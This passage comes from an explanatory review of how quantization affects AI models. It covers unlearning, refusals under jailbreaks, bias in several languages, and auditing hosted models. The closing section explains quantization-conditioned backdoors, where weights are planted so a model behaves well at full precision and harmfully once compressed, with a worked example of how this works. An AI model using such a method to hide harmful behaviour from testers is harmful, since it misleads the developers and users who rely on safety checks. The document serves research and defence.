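Newer unlearning methods reportedly lose less of their effect after quantization. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept the score for reciting the novels at 0.9 at 4 bits, but the score for answering questions about the news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of unlearned material at 8 or 4 bits on MUSE or on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, but it did find some loss of general ability at 4 bits.

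*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) avoids the rounding problem by leaving the weights unchanged and redirecting the model's activations as it runs. Its overall scores at 4 and 8 bits agreed to within 0.01 in five of six settings. But the unwanted knowledge stays in the weight file, and anyone who has the file can run it without the redirection. Distilling the unlearned model into a new network, described earlier, addresses the knowledge in the weights but needs far more compute.

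### Does the argument extend to safety training?

Safety training also adjusts an existing model, so rounding might erase a light adjustment in the same way. In an experiment that comes close to testing this, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to answer "I do not know" to questions about certain famous people. Its score on those questions fell from 76.4 to 25.7, then rose to 47.3 after quantization to 4 bits. When the questions used adversarial wording, the score fell from 77.7 to 34.2, then rose to 66.9.

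Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*, found a similar effect with a conversational style. They lightly fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on stylized dialogues, which raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 out of 2. Rounding to 8-bit floating point cut the score to 1.081, while general ability held steady. Searching for the scale with the smallest rounding error lowered the style score further, in one case to 0.260. Choosing the scale to preserve the direction of each weight's update restored the score to 1.718.

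Rounding was probably unusually likely to erase updates in this case, because DeepSeek released the starting weights in an 8-bit format, so they already sat on permitted values. If a weight starts at exactly 0.30 and permitted values are 0.1 apart, rounding erases every update smaller than 0.05. None of these updates can carry the weight across a rounding boundary, which would enlarge the change to a full step. The same risk applies to anyone who adds a light safety patch to a model released in low precision and then rounds it back to the same format.

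Evidence from full safety training is harder to interpret. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and measured the effect on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.3% before fine-tuning and 62.6% after it. When the fine-tuned model was quantized with QuaRot, one of the better quantizers, it scored 54.8%, which looks like a partial return to its state before fine-tuning. But its average accuracy on general tasks also fell, from 68.0% to 63.0%, below the 67.2% it had before fine-tuning. General damage could therefore account for much of the drop in its SafetyBench score.

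Kaya's results also count against simple erasure, because the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused more jailbreaks, whereas a build that had lost its safety training should refuse fewer. The small-update argument is most convincing for brief training at a low learning rate, such as a late patch for one kind of request. A developer can check whether quantization erased such a patch by quantizing the model from before and after the patch with the same settings and counting how many stored values differ. If almost none do, the build cannot contain much of the patch. If many do, the patch may still not work, since quantization may have exaggerated some of the changes, so the developer still has to test the build's behaviour.

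## Rare inputs, social groups and languages

A model's average performance on a test set can stay level after compression while its performance on a few kinds of input gets much worse. Researchers first studied this closely in image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. For every test image, they found the label that each set of 30 predicted most often. If the two labels differed, they called the image a pruning-identified exemplar. Using 30 networks reduces the effect of any one unusual training run, and the method doesn't require knowing the correct label.

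On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But the most common label changed on 10.3% of the images, and 637 classes gained or lost accuracy significantly relative to the average. The losses were larger than the gains, so much of the drop in accuracy was concentrated in a few classes.

Rounding to 8 bits affected only 119 classes, some of them probably by chance. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the study's threshold by chance, and 16-bit storage, which should change almost nothing, produced 58. The most common label also changed on about 4% of images with either 16-bit or 8-bit storage, probably because different training runs disagree on close calls. The effects of heavy pruning clearly exceed those of 16-bit storage, but the effects of 8-bit rounding barely do.

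The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which labelled only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they found several objects in 59% of the affected images and 40% of the others. They also judged the official label incorrect or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. These findings fit the earlier account of small margins.

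Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, asked whether such losses fall on particular groups of people. Their networks classified celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4% and raised the rate of wrongly labelling someone blond by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women.

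Those are relative increases from low starting points. The underlying rates rose from about 0.9% to 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to 4.4% for women. The rate of missing blond hair shows the opposite pattern, rising from 19% to 27% for women and from 63% to 68% for men, so which sex was affected more depends on the kind of error. The difference by age is clearer, with total error rising from 5.7% to 7.8% for older people and from 5.2% to 6.2% for young people.

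### How a large loss disappears in an average

Suppose 100 of 10,000 test prompts are in one language. Compression lowers the model's score on those prompts from 90% to 60% and leaves the average for the rest unchanged. The model gets 30 more prompts wrong, so its overall score falls by 0.3 percentage points. In general, if group *g* makes up a share *p_g* of the test and its score changes by Δ_g, the average changes by

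$$\Delta = \sum_g p_g\,\Delta_g = 0.01 \times (-30) + 0.99 \times 0 = -0.3$$

By the formula from Zhuang and colleagues, a tester would need about 87,000 prompts to reliably detect an overall change of 0.3 points if the original and the build disagree on 10% of all prompts. Testing the group by itself would take only about 35 prompts, even if the two models disagreed on 40% of them. A random sample would need about 3,500 prompts to include 35 from the group.

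Sampling each group separately therefore takes much less testing, but the tester has to know which groups to sample. Comparing the original and compressed models' labels, as Hooker and colleagues did, helps when nobody has recorded group membership, because people can review the cases where the labels differ.

### Why the same texts suffer under different methods

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found that different quantization methods tend to damage the same inputs, so switching methods is unlikely to protect a badly affected group. They quantized four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits and measured how much this lowered the probability the models assigned to each of 10,000 English web documents. Across 50 pairs of methods, the drops for individual documents had an average correlation of 0.82. The correlation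 was weaker for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.66.

Their explanation concerns a step called RMSNorm, which rescales a layer's activations **z** before the layer multiplies them by its weights:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{z}) = \boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \frac{\mathbf{z}}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{z})}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{z}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

Here *d* is the number of channels and **γ** holds one learned factor per channel. The factors tend to be smallest for the channels with the largest outliers.

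For example, the activations (10, 1, 1, 1) have an RMS of about 5, so normalising them with factors (0.1, 1, 1, 1) gives roughly (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The activations (1, 1, 1, 1) have an RMS of 1, and the same factors give (0.1, 1, 1, 1). The second set started out smaller but is now more than four times as large overall. If rounding has changed the last channel's weight by 0.04, the output error is about 0.008 for the first set and 0.04 for the second.

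Documents that produce few outliers therefore amplify rounding errors more, whichever method caused them, and the errors accumulate across layers. Small activations in the original model's last layer predicted large losses at 3 bits, with average correlations between −0.66 and −0.80 depending on the model. On the worst-affected documents, a 3-bit build of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model had a perplexity of 8.67, compared with 5.60 for the original. Restoring the last seven layers' weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 8.05, but replacing one set of activations in the upper half of the network with the original's values lowered it to 6.13. Most of the increase in perplexity therefore came from accumulated errors in the activations.

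Compression does not always harm rare material most. For Llama-3-70B with 3-bit AWQ, the average log-probability per token fell by 0.14 on the documents that the original model predicted worst, but by 0.67 on those it predicted best. In a test of factual knowledge, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model lost more than 10% of its accuracy on moderately popular subjects and lost least on the rarest and the most popular. The loss on the rarest subjects may be small partly because the original model had learned few of those facts.

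In Kaya's experiments, AWQ reproduced one model's change in refusal but not the other's. This need not conflict with the correlation between methods, because the two studies measured different things. An input can be sensitive to almost any rounding error, while the particular error still determines whether the model refuses or complies when the decision is close.

### Stereotypes and unsupported guesses

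*Beyond Perplexity*, a 2024 paper by Zhichao Xu and colleagues, was an early comparison of how compression affects several kinds of harm. According to *QuantiBias*, it covered toxic text, unfair representation of groups and dialect bias, and found that generated text could become less safe while task accuracy held steady. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* adds that pruning could reduce toxic output while making the representation of groups worse, and that moderate quantization mostly preserved a model's existing biases.

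*Quantization Undoes Alignment*, by Rath and Maliakkal, followed individual questions across five precision levels. It tested three models on 12,148 questions from BBQ, a bias test. Each of these questions involves two people from different social groups and does not give enough information to choose between them, so the correct answer is always "unknown". Each model answered every question five times.

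The researchers then took the questions on which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer in five tries, and counted how many of them each compressed build gave that answer to at least once. The share was 0.1–0.9% at 8 bits and 2.2–5.6% at 4 bits. At 3 bits it was 6.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Phi-3.5-mini. Questions selected this way will get some stereotyped answers later by chance, but the low 8-bit figures show that this effect is small.

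The overall rates of each answer suggest a different interpretation of the change. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the two rates Rath and Maliakkal report.

| Answer, average of three models | 16 bits (%) | 3 bits (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Unknown" (correct) | 76.4 | 63.1 |
| Stereotyped group | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Other group | 6.1 | 12.7 |

Stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 percentage points and answers naming the other group by 6.6. The builds guessed more often, but the extra guesses split almost evenly between the two groups. Rath and Maliakkal argue that models lose their ability to withhold judgement and fall back on stereotypes from their early training. The totals support the first claim much better than the second. On questions that had nearly always drawn a stereotyped answer, the rate of such answers also fell, from 96% to 71% at 3 bits.

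Ordinary quality checks would have given some warning. The paper's summary reports that perplexity rose by less than 3% for all three models at 4 bits, but its detailed results show increases of 2.8% for Mistral, 4.0% for Qwen and 10.5% for Phi.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 tests and found no general drift towards more bias. After correction for multiple comparisons, 11.4% of the overall bias scores changed significantly, and improvements were about as common as deteriorations. Even where the overall score did not change significantly, up to 21% of answers in open-ended conversations and 13–14% in two multiple-choice tests flipped between biased and unbiased.

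Within some social groups, the flips did not cancel out. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. The largest changes among many groups tend to overstate the real effect, because chance helps determine which groups show them. Larger models were not consistently more stable. Bias could improve for a group in one model family and worsen for the same group in another, so a developer can't assume that a group unharmed in one model will be unharmed in the next.

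Hua and colleagues found almost no change in overall bias on BBQ, partly because they did not test below 4 bits. They also scored answers differently, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each option instead of having it write an answer. "Unknown" received almost no probability, so their results could hardly have shown the model becoming less likely to choose it.

### Open-ended answers in eight languages

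Multiple-choice tests miss stereotypes that a model introduces when it writes freely. *QuantiBias* gave 320 everyday requests in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to builds of Qwen3.6-27B. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the judge, found a stereotype in 23.8% of the 4-bit build's replies and about 27% of replies from lower-precision builds. The same builds correctly answered about 97% of ambiguous questions in BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test, and still refused nearly all directly harmful requests.

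The study did not run the open-ended requests on the 16-bit original, so it cannot show that compression caused the stereotypes. It does show that refusal and multiple-choice tests can miss them. On a second set of prompts, the share of continuations that the same judge rated as biased rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits, which is better evidence of an effect at very low precision.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The published list of stereotypes includes a Spanish speech that praised Bolivian and Ecuadorian colleagues for their dedication, which was what the user had asked for. Another entry, from a German exchange, does show a clear change for the worse. The user asked which nationalities would suit hard-working characters in a brochure. The 4-bit build replied that diligence does not belong to particular nationalities, while the 1-bit build wrote about Korean discipline.

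The rate measured from Claude's labels rose with compression in Russian, Japanese and Chinese and stayed level in English and German. The requests differed between languages, so this does not establish that some languages are more vulnerable than others.

### Languages that lose more

Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, compared scores across languages in four models with 8 to 103 billion parameters. In the largest model, quantization lowered scores by 0.7% for languages written in the Latin alphabet and 1.9% for others. In the smallest, the losses were 3.0% and 3.7% respectively. The type of task mattered more than the script. With 4-bit weights, a 35-billion-parameter model lost 13.1% of its score on mathematics problems in languages other than English, but only 0.7% on translation into English.

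Human evaluators noticed much more damage than the automatic tests detected. For the largest model at 4 bits, the automatic scores fell by 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese, while human evaluations fell by 16.6% and 16.0%. These percentages are not on the same scale, because the automatic ones are changes in test scores and the human ones come from annotators choosing between the original model's reply and the compressed model's. A slight but consistent loss of quality could change many of those choices. The human evaluations also give no sign that quality fell more in Japanese than in French.

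Quantization sometimes improved results. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits slightly raised the 35-billion-parameter model's average, because it translated better and replied in the requested language more often, but the average concealed a 5.5% drop in its mathematics score. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) argues against averaging translation scores across languages because they are not comparable. It reports six languages separately, from French to Zulu.

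The main evidence on safety comes from *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, by Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto. They gave three models the harmful requests from MultiJail in English, Korean and Arabic. The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge model labelled safe. The last column shows the results with their repair, described below.

| Model and language | Original | GPTQ, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | AWQ with protected weights |
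|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 15.3 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 74.5 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
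| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 72.3 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

Across the six 4-bit builds, the safe rate fell by an average of 0.9 points in English, 5.7 in Korean and 6.5 in Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of the decline. Two 8-bit methods that set the scale for activations as the model runs, FP8 and LLM.int8(), changed the Korean and Arabic rates by less than 4 points.

The largest falls were in the GPTQ build of Llama, but they are hard to attribute to a loss of safety alone. That build's accuracy on SafetyBench dropped from 76.5% to 34.7%, which suggests the build was badly damaged in general. Some of the replies that were no longer safe may also have been invalid rather than harmful.

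The changes in fairness measured in English, French, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish are mostly small. On MBBQ, a translated version of BBQ, no bias score moved by more than 0.015 on a scale from −1 to 1, except those of the broken SmoothQuant build described in the opening section. Al Hakim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that quantization tends to make models less fair. For ambiguous questions, the bias score subtracts answers that contradict a stereotype from answers that follow it, so it too can hide changes. It stays the same if a model guesses more often but equally in both directions.

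### What calibration text can explain

The language of the calibration text may partly explain why compression causes uneven losses between languages. Suppose one of a layer's channels has a value of 10 on English text and 1 on Korean, and another has a value of 1 on English and 10 on Korean. Rounding changes the weight for each channel by 0.04, and AWQ can cut one of those errors to 0.01. With English calibration text, AWQ reduces the error in the first channel's weight. The largest possible output error is then 10 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.04 = 0.14 on English and 1 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.41 on Korean. With Korean calibration text, the two output errors are swapped.

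*QuantiBias* derives a general version of this argument for a quantizer that gives more precision to the weights that matter most for its calibration text. The random movement in the margin of a decision then has a variance of at least

$$\sigma^2 \ge \frac{\theta\,\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2}{C}$$

where **s** records how strongly each weight affects the margin, θ depends on the bit budget, and *C* measures how much the calibration text relies on the same weights. Halving *C* doubles the minimum variance. The proof assumes an idealized quantizer, and nobody has measured *C* for stereotypes or refusals. The paper treats a rise in open-ended bias as evidence that *C* is low for bias, but Claude's labels on the eight-language requests show little rise.

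Calibration text can't fully explain why compression harms some languages more than others. Marchisio and colleagues used 128 English samples to calibrate GPTQ and SmoothQuant, but they quantized the 8-billion-parameter model with a method that needs no calibration text, and languages in non-Latin scripts still lost slightly more performance. The same pattern could arise if the model was weaker in those languages before compression and so had smaller margins.

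None of these studies changed only the language of the calibration text. A direct test would be to quantize the same model twice with GPTQ, calibrating once on English text and once on a mixture of languages, and compare the two versions' refusals in each language. The test would need several samples of each kind of text, because Hong and colleagues found that the choice of sample alone can change some scores by several points.

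### Keeping critical weights at full precision

Al Hakim and colleagues try to prevent the losses by finding the weights that matter most for safety and fairness and leaving them unrounded. For each weight θ, they calculate how sensitive the model's loss is to that weight on three kinds of text. The sensitivity *I* is the squared gradient, averaged over 128 examples. The score for safety is

$$\mathrm{SafeScore}(\theta) = I_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(\theta)$$

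with *I*_safe measured on AdvBench and *I*_gen on ordinary instructions. The fairness score has the same form, but uses pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, with Wikipedia as the ordinary text. Subtracting the general term favours weights that matter specifically for safety or fairness. The method adds the two scores, keeps the highest-scoring 60% of weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

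As the table shows, the protected builds were safer than ordinary AWQ builds in every case except Gemma in English. The improvement carried over to Korean and Arabic even though AdvBench is in English. But the protected builds average 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, nearly three times as many as an ordinary 4-bit build and more than an 8-bit one. The 8-bit builds are the fairer comparison, since they mostly stayed close to their originals with fewer bits.

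Protecting 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits per weight. In Llama, this reduced the success rate of attacks from the English HEx-PHI set to 6.7%, from 9.7% in the original model, but also lowered SafetyBench accuracy by 2.7 points. The multilingual results cover only the setting that protects 60% of the weights.

Some improvements are also puzzlingly large. Llama's safe rate in Korean rose from 15.2% in the original to 66.1% in the protected build, whereas a method that only preserved behaviour should have brought it back to about 15%. The mixture of exact and rounded weights must have changed how the model responds, perhaps by making it refuse more requests of all kinds. The protected build showed no loss of quality on a general test of instruction-following, but the study did not measure over-refusal in any language.

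## What is known about the compressed models people use

Researchers made most of the compressed models in these experiments themselves, so they knew the original model, the compression method and the settings. People who use a compressed model often know much less, because someone else made it.

### Who makes the builds

Volunteers make many of the builds that people run at home. A developer publishes the original model, a volunteer converts it to GGUF at several sizes, and users download the file that fits their hardware. Levine and colleagues counted 177,691 GGUF models in May 2026. In 2025, Egashira and colleagues estimated that there were more than 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face and more than 100 million downloads through popular programs. These figures cover different sets of files, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

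Companies also make compressed builds. After Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, Unsloth published quantized copies for machines with 250 gigabytes of disk and memory combined, according to *Born To Be Agentic*. A model that size fits in that space only if it uses at most two bits per weight.

Many other people use a model through a hosting company and never see the file. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that 23 of the 29 hosts on the AI Ping service offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. The researchers work for the company behind AI Ping. They list quantization among the ways hosts differ but did not measure it, so their data cannot show how many of the 23 served a compressed copy. They also found that customers kept using older models such as Qwen2.5-72B after newer versions were released, so safety audits of older models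 still have some practical value.

### Models released at low precision

Some developers release the low-bit model as the official version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Moonshot did with Kimi K2 Thinking. Their safety results apply to the file people download only if they ran the safety tests, and not just the quality benchmarks, on that file.

Other developers offer several precisions, so anyone reporting a safety result has to state which one they tested. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports using the developer's own 8-bit floating-point release of Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B and a 16-bit release of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, and names the version of vLLM that ran each. Its Qwen results apply directly to the 8-bit release, and someone running the model at another precision would need a separate comparison.

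Publishers can make that comparison themselves. The October 2026 release of *Chinese Decision*, a family of small models that choose among listed options, includes 8-bit GGUF versions. Its developers tested the models on an existing benchmark of 307,900 decisions. Quantizing a model, or merging its separately trained LoRA matrices into the main weights, changed 0.4–1.1% of its top choices but did not change its accuracy. This is reassuring for routine classification, but the benchmark does not test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

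### Comparing a hosted model with the published weights

Customers of a hosting company cannot inspect the weights, but they can compare replies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to commercial services and to Meta's published weights for four Llama models. They compared sets of replies rather than single replies, because sampled replies differ even when the model is the same.

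They measured how often two replies to a prompt have the same character in the same position. Let *A* be the average agreement between pairs of replies, *P* the reference and *Q* the hosted model. The distance between the two models is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = A_{PP} + A_{QQ} - 2A_{PQ}$$

where MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose the reference answers a question with "A" half the time and "B" half the time, while the hosted model answers "A" 80% of the time. Two reference replies agree 50% of the time, two hosted replies 68%, and one of each 50%. The distance is 0.50 + 0.68 − 1.00 = 0.18. If both models answered in the same proportions, it would be zero. To rule out chance, the researchers compared the measured distance with the distances that arise when both sets of replies come from the same model.

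In simulations with about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (models offered by particular hosts) at nine companies. They flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision.

Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four at the search company Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Some of these failures may have causes other than quantization. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and its replies varied less than the reference's, which could come from altered sampling settings.

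Passing the test does not rule out quantization either. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that alter a model's output. One was Together.ai, which disclosed quantization, and its endpoints passed every test. Either the quantization did not affect those endpoints or the test missed it. (Liang co-founded Together.ai, which the paper discloses.)

The prompts were Wikipedia articles to continue, coding tasks and ordinary instructions. Passing or failing on them therefore does not show how many harmful requests an endpoint would refuse.

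### Why quantization is hard to detect from outside

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the hosted model. The tester generates 100 replies to the same prompt from a trusted copy and ranks all the replies by how predictable their words are under the trusted copy. If the two models are the same, the hosted model's reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its ranks cluster over 100 prompts, this indicates that the models differ.

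The researchers simulated a dishonest host that sends some requests to a substitute model. The table gives the detection rate averaged over every proportion of substituted requests, from none to all.

| Advertised model | 8-bit substitute (%) | 4-bit substitute (%) | Hidden jailbreak prompt (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.9 | 39.2 | 85.8–89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2 | 64.2 | not tested |
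| Mistral-7B | 4.9 | 58.6 | 89.2–89.5 |

The test flagged the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral no more often than its allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, which is no better than chance. It detected 4-bit versions much more often, but less reliably than it detected a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules.

Zhu and colleagues also tested four live endpoints and found clear differences in two, both serving Llama. Gao and colleagues' method flagged a third endpoint 100% of the time because the host left out the space at the start of each reply. Restoring the space reduced that rate to 21%, so a harmless difference in software can look like a changed model.

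Later work has not solved either problem. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that a tester's ability to detect a 4-bit copy sold as 16-bit depends on both the prompt and the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost of an audit to less than five cents by repeatedly asking models to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. The test reliably detected when an entirely different model had been substituted, but a changed system prompt or sampling setting could also trigger it.

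Token probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a tester with a trusted copy of the model for comparison can use them to detect even quantization reliably. But many hosts do not provide them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter provided token probabilities.

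### Changes after a model goes live

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used those probabilities to follow 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in models with downloadable weights, whose users might expect the most stability.

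The method does not show whether the host changed the precision, the software or the model itself. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without seeing its token probabilities. The method searches for very short prompts for which an endpoint gives different first words to repeated requests at temperature 0, a sign that two tokens are nearly tied. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the endpoint then gives the same word every time.

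Over 23 days, this method found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints. The researchers confirmed from a public changelog that one occurred because Together.ai had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer model with 14 billion parameters. A safety test of the first model would have provided little evidence about the safety of the second. None of the eight has a confirmed link to quantization.

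### Moonshot's comparison of Kimi hosts

Developers are better placed to check hosts because they can compare each one with their own service. Moonshot's first tool for this checked how hosted versions of Kimi K2 call software tools. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* announced its extension to a newer model. After users reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, Moonshot built a broader set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Many of the odd scores came from wrong sampling settings, but Moonshot then found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions.

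One check, for tool calling, measures whether a host's model calls a tool in the same situations as Moonshot's. The public testing package EvalScope includes a version of this check, *k2 verifier*, which uses 2,000 prompts and summarizes the agreement as an F1 score. The score falls when the host's model makes extra calls or misses calls. Because Moonshot's own service is the standard, a host that corrected one of Moonshot's mistakes would also lose points.

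The full Kimi Vendor Verifier has six parts, covering sampling settings, reading text in images, other visual questions, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics test, AIME 2025, requires long answers. Moonshot includes it partly because short tests can miss KV cache faults and damage from quantization. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each.

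A compressed model's low score may have causes other than compression. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's tool-calling results in vLLM, and its main advice is to use Kimi K2 files with updated chat templates.

None of the suite's six parts tests refusal, so a host could pass all of them with a build that no longer refuses many of the requests the original model refused. A refusal test could work like the tool-calling check, since refusing a request is also a yes-or-no decision that a tester can compare with the developer's own service.

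### Refusals on live services

One audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), scored harmful replies from live services, but it concerned resellers suspected of swapping models. It compared three unofficial resellers with the official services of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Of the 24 reseller endpoints it examined, 11 gave replies that matched a different model from the one advertised.

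The researchers sent jailbreaks to both kinds of service, and a judge model scored how harmful the replies were. The resellers scored higher in some cases and lower in others. With one jailbreak, a reseller's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the official service. With another, the resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 0.67, compared with 0.90 for the official service. That lower score may reflect a weaker model rather than better safety training. Their Gemini answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's, and the jailbreak reverses the characters of the request, so a weaker model may have failed to read it.

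There are hardly any documented cases of ordinary compression harming users. Known failures of live services tend to have other causes. For example, Chauvin and colleagues (2026) cite faults in Anthropic's serving system that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that compression is harmless, because to trace a harmful reply to compression, an investigator would need the exact build and would have to run the same request on the original model many times. Hosts rarely provide the information needed to do this.

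### Who has to disclose or retest

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* recommends that hosts publish token probabilities and the exact model version, including how they quantized it. It also recommends attestation, in which secure hardware certifies which program and weights are running. This would show a customer which build produced a reply, but someone would still have to test that build's refusals.

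European rules are unlikely to place that duty on someone who only quantizes a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, though this threshold is only indicative. Plain rounding involves no training, and GPTQ and AWQ only run a small sample of text through the model, so all three fall far below the threshold.

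The amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its refusals will change. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, six steps of fine-tuning removed most of a model's refusals, and some of Kadadekar's GPTQ builds lost about half of theirs with no training. Under this test, a volunteer could publish a similar build without becoming responsible for checking its safety.

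## Models built to misbehave only after compression

A volunteer who publishes a GGUF build usually starts from an original that someone else made. If that person planted unwanted behaviour in the weights that appears only after quantization, the volunteer can follow the normal steps and publish a harmful build without knowing it. Researchers call this a *quantization-conditioned backdoor*, and tests of the original may not reveal it. An ordinary backdoor is triggered by a particular word or image in the input, but *ReQOR* (2026) explains that quantization itself can be the trigger here.

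Since at least 2021, researchers have made models that misbehave only after compression. These results matter even to someone who trusts every developer, because each working example shows that good behaviour in the original model does not guarantee good behaviour in the compressed one.

### Many originals, one build

Rounding discards information. Suppose each weight is rounded to the nearest seventh. Every weight between 0.50 and about 0.64 then becomes 4/7 (about 0.57), so the build doesn't show whether the original weight was, say, 0.52 or 0.58.

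Suppose, for simplicity, that a model refuses a harmful request if this weight is below 0.55 and complies otherwise. The original with 0.52 refuses and the original with 0.58 complies. Both compress to the same build, which has a weight of about 0.57 and complies. A tester who examined only the original with 0.52 would see it refuse.

The number of originals that compress to the same build grows rapidly with the number of weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, about 37 values round to 4/7. Ten weights in that range can take nearly five quadrillion combinations of values without changing the build, provided the scale of their block stays the same. A language model has billions of weights, so someone who controls the training can search the many originals that lead to a harmful build for one that behaves well.

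Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, put the argument formally. If *Q* is the quantizer, the originals that share a build with model *M* form the set

$$\mathcal{E}_Q(M) = \{M' : Q(M') = Q(M)\}$$

They prove that two members of this set can behave differently. The proof adjusts a weight that affects some output, keeping it within its rounding interval, so that the original's output changes but the build stays the same. This shows only that the outputs differ, perhaps in the tenth decimal place. Experiments are needed to determine whether one member can be harmless and another dangerous. If so, a guarantee of safety has to name the build it covers.

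### From image classifiers to language models

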